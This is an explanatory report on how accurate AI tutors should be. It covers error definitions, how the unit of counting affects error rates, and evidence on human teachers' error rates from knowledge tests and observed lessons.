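# How accurate should AI tutors be? Error limits measured against human teachers and textbooks

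## Errors in teaching and the two ways to set a limit

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one learner at a time through conversation. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Language models sometimes write false statements. Teachers make mistakes and textbooks contain them too, and schools have always tolerated some.

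Suppose a school is considering an AI tutor for its pupils. A fourteen-year-old asks the tutor for help with a homework problem. A dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides of length x and y, one of the x sides has a 10-foot gap for a gate, and she has to write an equation linking x and y. The tutor gives her a clear explanation. Across all the pupils' questions, about one in every hundred replies is wrong. Whether the school finds this acceptable will depend on what it counts as wrong, what the error rate is calculated over, and what it thinks the tutor should be compared with.

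### What an AI tutor is in 2026

Developers turn a general language model into a tutor mainly by writing instructions for it. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, which set adults the fencing problem, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the problem, the correct equation and a ready-made explanation. They told it to withhold the answer and lead the learner there through small questions. The British maths platform Eedi and Google's LearnLM Team did something similar with a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes their trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The instructions called for short sentences and one question at a time, and the model also received the pupil's wrong answer and a note on the misconception that usually causes it. Khanmigo, the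 tutor of the American non-profit Khan Academy, has an extra safeguard for maths exercises, which Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*. A separate component checks the pupil's working by running it as computer code, and the language model gets the result before it replies.

AI tutors also differ in whether a person checks the model's replies before the learner sees them. In the Eedi trial, 17 qualified teachers read every draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes Tutor CoPilot, in which a human tutor talks with the pupil and picks from three suggested replies. Khanmigo's replies go straight to the pupil. England's planned AI tutors may work the same way. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors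 tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports a complaint by the vice-president of the Tutors' Association that nothing guarantees an educator "in the loop" when a child uses them.

Much of the help that learners get from AI comes from general chatbots not set up as tutors. Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork* reports a Pew Research Center finding that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for schoolwork and 10% relied on them for most of it. In a Chinese survey of more than 8,500 pupils, reported in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026), 71% said they used AI to complete homework. Pupils use purpose-built tutors less. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools who had Khanmigo beside their maths exercises for up to two years. It found that 96% tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged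 it on only a third of the days they practised.

### What counts as an error

An error here means a statement or judgement made in teaching that is incorrect by the standards of the subject at the level taught. A chemistry teacher who draws electrons in neat shells for twelve-year-olds is therefore simplifying, not making an error. An auditor who counts every simplification as an error will report far more errors than one who doesn't.

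Errors come in five main kinds. The correct equation for the fenced yard is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, and a tutor could go wrong over it in each of these ways:

| Kind of error | Example from the fencing problem |
|---|---|
| False statement | The tutor tells the pupil that a gate adds 10 feet to the fencing the yard needs. |
| Wrong solution | The tutor gives the equation as 2x + 2y + 10 = 500. |
| Correct answer marked wrong | The pupil writes x + y = 255, which is the same equation rearranged, and the tutor rejects it. |
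| Wrong answer accepted | The pupil forgets the gate, writes 2x + 2y = 500, and the tutor congratulates her. |
| Imprecise language | The tutor calls the 500 feet "the perimeter", although the perimeter with the gate is 510 feet. |

Khan Academy counts three kinds of maths error by its tutor: giving invalid maths, rejecting a pupil's valid work and accepting invalid work. A textbook can misjudge a pupil's work only through a wrong entry in its answer key, whereas a tutor or teacher can misjudge any attempt the pupil shows them.

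An AI tutor can also make false statements about the conversation itself. The checklist in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) has separate entries for replies that invent part of the pupil's work, replies that invent details of the task, and incorrect feedback. Teachers in the Eedi trial identified five faulty drafts among 3,617, three of which misreported the conversation. In one of these, the model attributed the answer "Certain" to a pupil, and the teacher changed the word to "Impossible". The fourth draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and the fifth contained stray Chinese characters, which a pupil would probably ignore.

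Eedi's teachers were looking for harmful or factually incorrect content. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on a statistics mock exam taken by 70 students, defines errors more broadly, as anything that might confuse, distract or mislead a student. Figures from the two studies aren't comparable without adjusting for this difference.

Much bad teaching contains nothing false. If a tutor gives a pupil the correct equation as soon as she asks, she may learn very little. England's Department for Education, in its product safety standards *Generative AI* (2026), expects tools for pupils to begin with hints and to show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. In the Eedi trial, teachers changed 926 drafts. Their most common reason, accounting for 44.3% of the changes, was pacing. Typically, the model kept questioning a pupil who had already got the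 answer and wanted to move on. Only the five drafts above contained something false. Bad pacing may well harm pupils' learning more than occasional arithmetic slips, but a limit on errors will not catch it, so schools have to check for it separately.

### Why an error rate needs a unit

An error rate is the number of errors per unit of teaching, such as a message, conversation, lesson or test item, so a rate of "one per cent" means almost nothing unless the unit is stated.

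The Eedi figure is a rate per message, five in 3,617 or about one in 720. Udeshi and colleagues report the percentage of conversations containing any maths that have a maths error, so a conversation with one error counts the same as a conversation with six. Leaving out conversations without maths also raises the rate. If 400 of 1,000 conversations involve maths and 20 of those contain a maths error, the rate is 5% of maths conversations but 2% of all conversations.

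Converting from messages to conversations takes one line of arithmetic. Say that 1% of a tutor's messages contain an error, that each conversation has ten messages from the tutor, and that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one message makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. Each message is then right with probability 0.99, and all ten are right with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 0.904. The remaining 9.6% of conversations, nearly one in ten, contain at least one error. For an error rate of p per message and n messages per conversation the formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and it climbs quickly:

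| Messages with an error | Conversations of 5 messages with at least one error | Conversations of 10 messages | Conversations of 30 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |

The tutor in the middle row is 99% accurate but goes wrong in one conversation out of ten, so a salesman and a critic could describe it very differently and both be right.

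Errors are probably not independent, because a tutor that misreads the task in its second message is likely to build on the misreading in its third and fourth. Suppose 1,000 conversations of ten messages contain 100 faulty messages. If every message in a bad conversation is wrong, the errors affect 10 conversations, or 1%. If they arrive in runs of five, they affect 20, or 2%. If no two fall in the same conversation, they affect 100, or 10%. An error rate of 1% of messages is therefore consistent with errors in anywhere from 1% to 10% of ten-message conversations, and the only way to find the actual share is to count the conversations that contain errors. A pupil who meets five errors in a row on one topic is also in a different position from five pupils who meet one each.

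The number of errors a pupil meets also depends on how much they use the tutor. If 1% of its messages contain an error, a pupil who gets five replies a week will meet about two errors in a forty-week school year, and one who gets a hundred will meet about forty. The light use that Oreopoulos and Low found would put many pupils nearer the first figure, but those pupils also get correspondingly little teaching from the tutor.

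The error rate also depends on when errors are counted. Supervising teachers at Eedi corrected the five faulty drafts before pupils saw them. But the later review for factual errors covered only the drafts that teachers had edited or rewritten, so it would have missed any mistake that a teacher approved without noticing. One in 720 is therefore best read as a minimum error rate for the model's drafts, and it does not measure the errors in what pupils read.

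Comparing AI tutors with human teachers has the same difficulty, because researchers usually count a teacher's errors per lesson or per test item. Counted per lesson and per conversation, a teacher who makes one mistake every ten lessons has the same error rate as a tutor that makes one every ten conversations, though a lesson may contain several hundred sentences and a conversation only a dozen.

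### The absolute and the comparative standard

Once the school has an error rate with a unit, it can set its limit in two ways. An absolute standard is a fixed limit, such as no more than one message in 200 with an error, that applies regardless of what instruction the pupil would otherwise have had. A comparative standard bases the limit on the measured error rate of the instruction that the AI tutor would replace or supplement.

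The best short argument for an absolute standard is that pupils often cannot tell a false explanation from a true one, so a school that gives them a tool is vouching for it, however poor the alternatives are. The best one for a comparative standard is that rejecting a tutor that makes fewer errors than a pupil's current source of help leaves that pupil with more errors. Both standards have other arguments in their favour and awkward consequences, but discussing these requires the evidence on teachers, textbooks and tutors first.

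The absolute and comparative tests can produce opposite results for the same product. If the absolute limit is errors in 1% of messages, a tutor with an error rate of 2% fails, but it passes the comparative test if the human tutors it would replace make errors in 3% of their messages. A tutor with an error rate of 0.8% passes the absolute test but fails the comparative one if the alternative is a well-checked set of worked solutions with an error rate of 0.1%.

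Official policy in England includes both a comparison with human tutors and an absolute threshold. The government's January 2026 announcement of its tutoring programme, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, called for tools of "a similar level of quality" to one-to-one tutoring. On its page *AI Classroom Tutors*, the government's AI unit promises benchmarks to ensure that the underlying technology "meets minimum standards before being trialled". Neither document gives a number, and the product safety standards, which call for a product to "consistently perform as intended", don't give a permitted error rate either. The AI unit adds that its benchmarks are not, at this stage, meant to help schools judge whether a tool suits them. For now, the school with the fencing problem has to work out its own limit. In the National Education Union's survey, *State of education*,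 49% of schools had no AI policy of any kind.

A comparative standard must also specify what the AI tutor is compared with. That should be what a given learner would otherwise get, which could be a teacher, a human tutor, a textbook or nothing. The choice matters because an AI tutor may outperform one of these but not another. Trials have used different comparisons. The Eedi trial used pre-written hints for some pupils and live human tutors for others. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of the AI tutor Medly in GCSE science, the comparison pupils did their usual revision. In Tennessee, the comparison group had other digital maths programs and small-group lessons with a teacher, according to the education news site Chalkbeat.

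Outside trials, the alternatives to an AI tutor vary more. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, distinguishes tutors that pupils use in class alongside a teacher from tutors that replace one, and sees particular promise for countries with severe teacher shortages. In England private tutoring can cost hundreds or even thousands of pounds a year, according to the government's call for bidders, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* (2026). One pupil in a class may therefore have a paid tutor while another has only a textbook. A third already asks a free chatbot all his questions, so his alternative is another language model, with no teaching instructions. A fourth gives up. Her alternative has no error rate because it involves no teaching, and although she hears nothing false, she still thinks that the gate makes no difference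 to the equation.

The school may know which of these pupils will be in a supervised maths session on a Tuesday morning. But the permanent secretary at the Department for Education has said she expects pupils to use the new tutors mainly outside the classroom, for things like homework. There, the school can only guess what each pupil would otherwise have done.

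## Written tests of what teachers know

A school that wants to compare an AI tutor with a teacher needs a human baseline, the measured accuracy of human teachers or tutors on a comparable task. The most direct way to get one is to give teachers a written test on the subject they teach. Such tests measure content knowledge, which is a teacher's mastery of the subject as distinct from skill in teaching it. Much of the evidence comes from sub-Saharan Africa, where many children finish primary school unable to read or do simple sums. It is a good guide to the teachers a pupil in Togo or Uganda would otherwise learn from, but a poor guide for the fourteen-year-old with the fencing problem.

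### Marking an imaginary pupil's work

The World Bank's Service Delivery Indicators are national surveys of schools and clinics that began in 2008. In each school, survey staff test up to ten teachers who work with the fourth grade, where pupils are typically about 11. For the test, each teacher marks an exam paper filled in with an imaginary pupil's answers.

*The Quality of Health and Education Systems Across Africa* (Gatti, Andrews and colleagues, 2021) reproduces some of the items. In the maths part, a pupil has written 44 + 33 = 77, 86 − 58 = 38 and 72 ÷ 9 = 7. The teacher records whether each answer is right and writes in the correct one. The subtraction should give 28. The pupil probably borrowed a ten for the units and then forgot to take it off the tens, a common mistake that is easy to miss when marking in a hurry. In the language part, the pupil began a sentence with "If" where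 only "Unless" makes sense.

A teacher who gets these items wrong has accepted a pupil's wrong answer or rejected a correct one, which are the errors that matter most in one-to-one tutoring. Guessing is also difficult, because the teacher has to give the right answer as well as a tick or a cross.

The subject paper and the teaching-skills paper last 35 minutes each. Teachers take them in groups, often at lunch or after lessons. Researchers chose the content after comparing the third- and fourth-grade curricula of a dozen African countries. The World Bank counts teachers who score at least 80% as having the minimum knowledge needed to teach effectively. This is a low bar by the standards people apply to software, since a teacher can meet it with one item in five wrong.

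### How many teachers reach the mark

In *Enrollment without Learning*, Bold, Filmer and colleagues (2017) analysed eight of these surveys from seven countries. The table gives the percentage of government-school teachers who scored at least 80% on three sets of tasks. The "harder language tasks" are grammar, filling gaps in a passage and correcting a pupil's composition. The last column shows how many teachers were missing from class on an unannounced visit.

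| Country and year | Fourth-grade language | Harder language tasks | Fourth-grade maths | Absent from class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya 2012 | 94% | 34% | 93% | 48% |
| Mozambique 2014 | 73% | 0% | 50% | 56% |
| Nigeria 2013 (four states) | 26% | 0% | 51% | 23% |
| Senegal 2010 | 81% | 6% | 75% | 31% |
| Tanzania 2010 | 60% | 0% | 78% | 53% |
| Tanzania 2014 | 49% | 1% | 79% | 47% |
| Togo 2013 | 57% | 0% | 49% | 40% |
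| Uganda 2013 | 90% | 16% | 70% | 57% |
| Average | 66% | 7% | 68% | 44% |

About a third of teachers had not mastered what their pupils were supposed to learn. Across the surveys, 91% of maths teachers could add two-digit numbers, 76% could subtract them and 68% could multiply them. Only 35% could solve an algebra problem, and 11% could interpret data in a graph. In language, teachers averaged 26 out of 100 for correcting a composition. A teacher with that score will leave most of the mistakes in an essay unmarked, and the pupil may reasonably take them for correct English or French.

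The drop from 66% to 7% in language comes entirely from a change in the tasks. Gatti and colleagues report that only 2% of Togo's fourth-grade teachers scored 80% or more on "the grade-level test", while the table gives 57% and 49% for the same country and year. The 2% figure probably reflects a wider set of tasks, so anyone using Togolese teachers as a baseline has to say which tasks they mean.

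The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. *The Lost Human Capital* (Bold, Filmer and colleagues, 2017) uses the same survey programme to estimate teachers' effective years of education, meaning the highest grade of the curriculum that a teacher has mastered. A teacher had to answer every question for a grade correctly to count as having mastered it. Under that rule the average teacher had 3.5 years of education in language and 3.7 in maths, and just over a third had mastered no more than the second-grade curriculum. When the researchers allowed some margin for slips at each grade, the average rose to 4.5 years, so about a year of the apparent shortfall came from counting slips as gaps in knowledge.

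Teachers' qualifications are a poor substitute for testing what they know. In a study by Gatti and colleagues of nine countries, including Niger, Morocco and Madagascar, 80% of teachers in the Nigerian sample had a postsecondary degree, the highest share of any country, yet their scores were relatively low. A standard that compares AI tutors with "a qualified teacher" therefore does not yet set a level of accuracy.

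The World Bank has since moved to newer school surveys, the Global Education Policy Dashboard, which also cover countries outside Africa. The World Bank's *Teaching that works* reports that 12,000 teachers in 13 education systems averaged 54% on tests at fourth-grade level. Countries still differ widely. The World Bank's *What is driving the learning crisis?* reports that in the first six countries surveyed, between 2019 and 2022, the share of teachers proficient in what they taught ranged from 0.3% in Madagascar to 38.4% in Peru. Ethiopia and Peru have now run second rounds (World Bank, 2026), so it will be possible to compare teachers' scores over time.

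### Tests of sixth-grade teachers

Two other programmes test teachers of older primary pupils. One is the Southern and Eastern Africa Consortium for Monitoring Educational Quality (SACMEQ), a network of 15 education ministries. Its multiple-choice teacher tests contain questions from the sixth-grade pupils' own test plus some harder ones. *Africa's Skill Tragedy* (Bietenbeck, Piopiunik and Wiederhold, 2015) combines the 2000 and 2007 rounds, covering 8,742 teachers in 13 countries and territories.

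One question was which of four statements is equivalent to x/2 < 7. In Kenya 83% of teachers chose the right answer, x < 14, and in Lesotho 43% did. A teacher guessing at random had one chance in four of being right. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed this way, and k is the share who knew, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.43 in Lesotho, which makes k about 24%. The same correction for Kenya gives 77%. Teachers don't guess quite at random, but multiple-choice results still overstate weak groups' knowledge more than strong groups'. The World Bank's marking exercise avoids most of this problem.

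An international study had given the same inequality to eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14, in 1995. In the United States, 47% got it right. Pupils did at least as well as Lesotho's teachers in 19 of the 39 mostly rich countries that took part, and in four they beat the average for teachers across the African countries. This is only one question, so it would be unwise to rank countries by it.

Bietenbeck and his co-authors excluded South Africa from that analysis because the teachers tested there might not represent the rest. South African teachers took no test in 2000, and in 2007 they could opt out, which 18% of those sampled did. If the 82% who took part averaged 60% and those who declined would have averaged 40%, the true average would be about 56%, and the published one would be nearly four points too high. Any average for South Africa's grade 6 maths teachers from that round may be off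 for the same reason. The World Bank surveys have a similar bias, since staff can test only the teachers who are at school that day. If absent teachers tend to know less, the scores in the table are also too high.

The other programme, PASEC, tested teachers in 14 French-speaking African countries in 2019 on the reading and maths that pupils should have learned by the end of primary school. Bietenbeck, Irmert and Sepahvand (2023) report in *Teacher quality and cross-country differences in learning in francophone Sub-Saharan Africa* that 16% of teachers scored below the lowest threshold in reading and 35% in maths. PASEC describes teachers at that level as needing special attention and targeted training. The average teacher scored below the maths threshold in four countries: Chad, Guinea and the two Congos.

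PASEC also tested whether teachers could tell why a pupil had gone wrong. In one question, a pupil asked to write "five thousand three hundred and twenty six" in figures has put 500030026, writing each part of the phrase as a separate number and joining them together. Half the teachers identified this, while 30% chose the vaguer explanation that the pupil didn't know place value well. A teacher who chooses the vaguer explanation makes no mathematical error, but the help that follows may well miss the pupil's problem. The Eedi trial avoided this difficulty by giving its AI tutor a note on the likely misconception along with the pupil's answer. Without such a note, the tutor has to identify the misconception itself, as the PASEC teachers had to.

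### Richer countries

There is much less test evidence on teachers in rich countries. In 2015 Bietenbeck, Piopiunik and Wiederhold found no dataset that let them compare African teachers directly with teachers in developed countries, so they used eighth-graders as the comparison instead. Two kinds of research partly fill this gap.

Hanushek, Piopiunik and Wiederhold used surveys of adult skills to compare teachers' average cognitive skills across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. They found that pupils did better where teachers' skills were higher. The surveys measure general ability and the study compares only national averages, so the results can't show whether a particular school's chemistry teacher understands chemistry.

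A second group of studies tests teachers on their own subject, usually in small samples. Sadler and colleagues, for example, tested 181 physical science teachers in American middle schools. Their study is one of several that link pupils' results to how well teachers understand the way pupils learn the subject and where they go wrong. Bietenbeck, Irmert and Sepahvand warn that these links are probably not causal, because better-prepared pupils may end up with better teachers.

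The OECD's recent *The importance of general pedagogical knowledge* presents the first international benchmark of what teachers know about teaching in general, such as how to assess pupils. The survey, which includes Portugal, Morocco and South Africa, does not test subject knowledge. None of the material reviewed here includes a large, representative test of English maths teachers, so an English school that wanted a human baseline for GCSE maths would have to test teachers itself.

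### How much a teacher's knowledge adds to learning

If gaps in teachers' knowledge did pupils no harm, a tutor's accuracy might not matter much either. Any harm is hard to measure because schools with knowledgeable teachers tend to differ in other ways. Their pupils may have richer parents, for instance, and would do better with any teacher.

Economists get round this by comparing each pupil with herself. They need tests in two subjects, usually maths and reading, for both pupils and teachers. Write the pupil's two results like this:

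- maths score = a + β × maths teacher's knowledge + chance
- reading score = a + β × reading teacher's knowledge + chance

The term a stands for everything about the pupil that affects both subjects equally, including ability, family and the state of the school. Subtract the second line from the first and a disappears:

- maths score − reading score = β × (maths teacher's knowledge − reading teacher's knowledge) + chance

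β is positive if pupils do relatively better in the subject their teacher knows relatively better. Researchers measure both teachers' knowledge and pupils' performance in standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, a person one standard deviation above the middle is at about the 84th percentile.

Estimates from data on individual pupils and teachers are small but consistent. Using the SACMEQ data, Bietenbeck, Piopiunik and Wiederhold found that one standard deviation more teacher knowledge raises pupils' scores by 0.04 standard deviations. In *The Lost Human Capital*, Bold and colleagues put the gain at about 0.09 after one year and cite a figure of 0.07 from Pakistan. A gain of 0.09 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Replacing a teacher at the 5th percentile of knowledge with one at the 95th would raise scores by 0.27 standard deviations, moving the same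 pupil to about the 61st percentile.

These gains fade, but pupils gain again each year they have a better-educated teacher. Bold and colleagues estimate that one extra effective year of teacher education gives a pupil 0.061 extra years of schooling in the first year, and that a little under half of any gain lasts into the next. After four years with such teachers, a pupil is therefore ahead by about 0.061 × (1 + 0.485 + 0.485² + 0.485³), or 0.11 years of schooling. Teachers in the sample would need 6.5 more effective years of education to reach the level their countries officially require. By this estimate, closing that gap would give pupils about three-quarters of a year more learning after four years at school, and remove 30% of their shortfall against the curriculum.

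The method assumes that knowledge matters equally in both subjects, that pupils with a special gift for maths do not seek out schools with strong maths teachers, and that parents do not hire tutors to make up for a teacher's weak subject. Bold and colleagues tested for this kind of sorting into schools by adding the scores of teachers in higher grades, who had never taught the pupils. Those scores had essentially no effect, as one would expect if the estimated effect came from the instruction of the pupils' own teachers. The estimated effect was also almost twice as large for pupils who had kept the same teacher for a second year.

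Bietenbeck and colleagues found a far larger gain, about 0.7 standard deviations, for the 14 PASEC countries. They had only each country's average teacher score, so they were in effect comparing 14 countries. A national average describes all the teachers a pupil has had since first grade, which could explain part of the difference from the other estimates. But a country that cares more about maths than reading may produce better maths teachers and better maths pupils without one causing the other. The researchers adjusted for adult literacy and numeracy but acknowledge that the adjustment may be imperfect. Estimates from individual teachers are more relevant to a school comparing one tutor with one teacher.

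For AI tutors I draw a limited lesson.

The gain from a more knowledgeable teacher comes from fewer errors but also from other benefits of knowing the subject, such as clearer explanations and better answers to unexpected questions, so it cannot be converted into an amount of learning lost per error. It was also measured in classrooms where many teachers had not mastered their pupils' curriculum, and tutors that are wrong in 1% or 0.5% of messages fall well outside that range of knowledge.

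In the SACMEQ countries, Bietenbeck and colleagues found that a teacher's subject knowledge helped more when pupils had textbooks and other resources, and less when the teacher was often away.

### When the teacher is absent

In these countries, the alternative to an AI tutor is often an absent teacher. Bold and colleagues' eight surveys found 44% of teachers missing from class, about half of whom were not at school. Fourth-graders got 2 hours 46 minutes of teaching in a scheduled day of nearly five and a half hours. Gatti and colleagues, using a slightly different definition and set of countries, put absence from class at 38%. In Tanzania, *Teacher Incentives and Attendance* (Schipper and Rodriguez-Segura, 2022) reports that only 38% of early-grade teachers were teaching in the classroom when researchers arrived unannounced.

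Teachers' knowledge and attendance don't go together across countries. Uganda's teachers were among the best in language, with 90% reaching the mark, but they had the highest rate of absence from class, at 57%. In the Nigerian states, only 26% reached the mark in language, but absence was the lowest, at 23%.

A teacher who misses half her lessons makes about half as many errors per school day, but only because she teaches less. Schools would get a fairer measure by counting errors per hour taught and reporting the hours of missed teaching alongside. An AI tutor that covers a lesson with no teacher adds some errors, but it also provides all of the teaching in that lesson.

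### From a test score to an error rate

A teacher who scores 70% on a test does not get 30% of what she tells her pupils wrong. She can work through the sums the night before a lesson, but survey staff give her the test with no time to prepare. She can follow the textbook line by line, in which case her accuracy depends largely on the book. She can also skip what she doesn't understand. Many of the teachers who could not read a graph probably never teach graphs, so they tell their pupils nothing false about graphs, but their pupils don't learn to read them.

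Preparation helps a teacher less with marking than with explaining a topic, because she can't know in advance what a pupil will write. A teacher who believes that 86 − 58 is 38 will very likely mark that answer correct in a pupil's exercise book. Test scores are therefore a better guide to how accurately teachers judge pupils' work than to how accurately they explain a topic. They can also make a teacher look too accurate, since someone who knows the material can still miscopy a number on the board. Only counting errors in real lessons can show whether test scores overstate or understate teachers' accuracy overall.

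A current language model can handle mathematics far beyond the primary curriculum, so an AI tutor would very probably get full marks or close to it on the same marking paper. That would put it above the average teacher in every country surveyed, since Gatti and colleagues found no country where the average teacher scored more than 80% in maths or 65% in language. This is a real advantage for a pupil whose teacher cannot subtract two-digit numbers.

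The score would still be a poor guide to how often the tutor makes mistakes in use. A tutor can't prepare for a lesson or steer away from a weak topic, because the pupil chooses the questions. It also has to keep track of a conversation, which no marking paper tests. The Eedi tutor made a mistake with a highest common factor that the same model would almost certainly avoid if given the question in a test.

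Short tests are also too imprecise to measure error rates this low. If its errors are independent, a tutor that is wrong on 1% of items will get a perfect score on a 30-item test about three times in four. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score shows only that the true error rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row. Thirty items are enough to tell a teacher who knows the fourth-grade curriculum from one who doesn't, but a school choosing between two AI tutors would need hundreds, preferably taken from its own pupils' conversations.

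## Errors observed in lessons

In *Learning Lessons from Instruction*, Hill, Litke and Lynch (2020) counted the errors in 1,735 filmed maths lessons by 329 American teachers of fourth and fifth grade (roughly ages nine to eleven).

The lessons took place in five city school districts on the East Coast between 2010 and 2012. Teachers picked the days, and researchers set up the cameras and left the room. Hill and colleagues divided the lessons, each 45 to 60 minutes long, into 13,166 segments of seven and a half minutes. Two trained raters scored every segment using the Mathematical Quality of Instruction, an observation instrument that covers how rich the mathematics is, what pupils do and what the teacher gets wrong. The figures below use one of the two raters' scores, chosen at random.

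| Problem in the teaching | Share of segments | Share of lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Major error | 6% | 29% |
| Imprecise language or notation | 16% | 50% |
| Unclear presentation | 10% | 37% |

In all, 68% of lessons had at least one of the three. Major errors were much rarer, appearing in about one segment in 17, or one for every two hours of teaching.

Major errors appeared in 6% of segments but 29% of lessons because a lesson had 7.6 segments on average, just as a conversation has more chances for an error than a single message. If major errors fell independently, about 37% of lessons (1 − 0.94^7.6) would contain one. The observed figure is lower, so the errors cluster, either because a confused explanation carries over into the next segment or because some teachers make far more errors than others. Imprecise language clusters even more. If it fell independently, it would appear in 73%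 of lessons, but raters found it in half.

### What the raters count

Raters learn the rules from training material such as Harvard's *Errors and Imprecision*. A major error makes the rater think "I can't believe that just happened". The module's example is a teacher who tells pupils to add fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators, which would make 1/5 + 2/5 equal 3/10. Rejecting a pupil's correct method also counts. In one training clip, a class is making up sums about 24 cows' legs. A pupil offers 24 divided by zero, and the teacher says this gives zero. This is a brief but major error, because division by zero has no answer.

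Language is imprecise when the mathematics is broadly right but the words or symbols are not. A teacher who writes 4 + 1 = 5 + 2 = 7 is adding correctly, but the first equals sign equates 5 with 7. "Division makes numbers smaller" is also imprecise unless the teacher specifies whole numbers, because 6 divided by a half is 12. So is "reducing" a fraction, because 12/16 and 3/4 are the same size. Raters ignore an occasional "timesing" for "multiplying".

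The third heading, lack of clarity, covers passages that leave the rater unsure of the mathematical point. One teacher began explaining why 7 + (−3) is 4 and ended up arguing that −4 was too small to be the answer. A passage can fall under two headings. In a lesson on surface area, a teacher compared a solid to a gift and said that "everything inside the box is the area", which is both unclear and wrong, because the space inside the box is its volume.

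Whether raters record an error depends partly on when it is corrected. They ignore a teacher's error if she corrects it within the same segment, but record it if she corrects it ten minutes later. Teachers often let a pupil's wrong answer stand on purpose and return to it, so raters count it against the teacher only if it is still uncorrected when the lesson ends. Raters also hold teachers responsible for errors they read out from a book. The published rates are therefore close to a rate of uncorrected errors, though they include some that the teacher corrected later in the lesson or the next day.

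A school that wouldn't mind an AI tutor talking about "reducing" fractions should leave the 16% for imprecise language out of its human baseline and compare the tutor's major errors with those of teachers.

### How far to trust the figures

Raters had to pass an exam and attend regular sessions to keep their scoring consistent. Hill and colleagues report average agreement between raters of 0.77 across all the elements they scored. When errors are rare, however, high overall agreement is weak evidence that two raters would pick out the same ones. Two raters who each marked 6% of segments at random as containing a major error would still agree on 89% of segments, nearly always because neither had marked an error.

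A second check on the scores is the share of the variation between teachers that reflects lasting differences between them, rather than the particular lessons and raters. *Effective teaching in elementary mathematics* (Blazar, 2015) estimates this share at 0.52 for errors, using the same instrument on filmed lessons from three East Coast districts in the same two years. By convention, researchers want at least 0.7, so a head teacher could not rely on a handful of filmed lessons to tell which of two colleagues makes more errors. The average over hundreds of teachers is much more reliable, because chance variation in individual scores largely cancels out. Leniency shared by all the raters does not cancel out, and they are trained to give teachers the benefit of the doubt over language and clarity.

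The sample is a bigger concern than the raters. Hill and colleagues found their districts through professional contacts. At least 70% of the pupils in each were not white, and between 60% and 80% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Over 60% of the teachers relied mainly on newer curriculum materials that stress reasoning, about twice the national share. In the four districts where the researchers invited teachers directly, 55% agreed to take part, and the researchers suspect that these teachers may have been more comfortable with maths. Volunteers who choose their own filming days probably make fewer errors than teachers in general. Some of the other features could raise or lower the rate, so 6% is a reasonable estimate for these classrooms in 2010–12 but a rough one for anywhere else. It also comes from primary maths, so an English school using it as a baseline for GCSE would be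 relying on a figure from a different country and age group.

### Strong and weak teachers

Hill and colleagues ranked the teachers by the overall quality of their maths teaching and looked closely at three groups, near the top, middle and bottom. The table gives the share of segments with each problem.

| Position in the ranking | Major errors | Imprecise language | Unclear presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
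| 90th percentile (8 teachers) | 7% | 9% | 3% |
| 50th percentile (16 teachers) | 8% | 21% | 9% |
| 10th percentile (15 teachers) | 9% | 20% | 12% |

The rates of major errors for the best and weakest teachers differ by only two percentage points. If the top eight taught as many filmed lessons as the average teacher, they contributed about 320 segments, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. The gaps in language and clarity are much wider.

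Some errors did more damage than others. A top teacher might say "vertexes" instead of "vertices", which would confuse nobody. A middling teacher, whom the researchers call Robert, asked how many pencils each of two children could get from 17 but did not say that the shares had to be equal. One pupil answered nine. The class then got confused about how many pencils were left over, and the problem took eight minutes.

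Arlene, a teacher ranked near the bottom, taught a lesson using a pan balance, with circles that weighed 5 and triangles that weighed 3. The unknown was how many of each shape would balance, such as three circles and five triangles. Arlene repeatedly told pupils that the circle itself was the variable, although its weight never changed. Hill and colleagues describe this as an imprecision, but it obscured the main idea of the lesson.

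A count of major errors therefore misses much of what separates these teachers.

### Science lessons and good materials

The evidence on science comes from fewer classrooms. In *Factors Influencing Science Content Accuracy in Elementary Inquiry Science Lessons*, Nowicki, Sullivan-Watts and colleagues (2013) observed 81 primary science lessons taught by student teachers and the experienced teachers who supervised them. Among the experienced teachers, 74% gave lessons that were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% of the student teachers. Eleven lessons failed to deliver accurate science at all, and student teachers taught nine of them.

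Nowicki and colleagues found no link between a teacher's accuracy and the number of science courses she had taken at college, her grades or her score on a general science test. Accuracy was linked to using ready-made science kits backed by training, enjoying teaching science and the grade taught. Blazar, by contrast, found that maths teachers with better content knowledge made fewer errors (a correlation of −0.46). The tests may partly explain the difference. Blazar's covered the mathematics that teachers use in their own classrooms, while a general science test may include little of what comes up in a lesson on, say, magnets. A kit also supplies much of the explanation, so the teacher's own knowledge probably matters less.

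Even in maths, a teacher's test result is a fairly weak predictor of how often she is wrong in class. A correlation of −0.46 means that differences in content knowledge account for only about a fifth of the variation in error scores (0.46² = 0.21).

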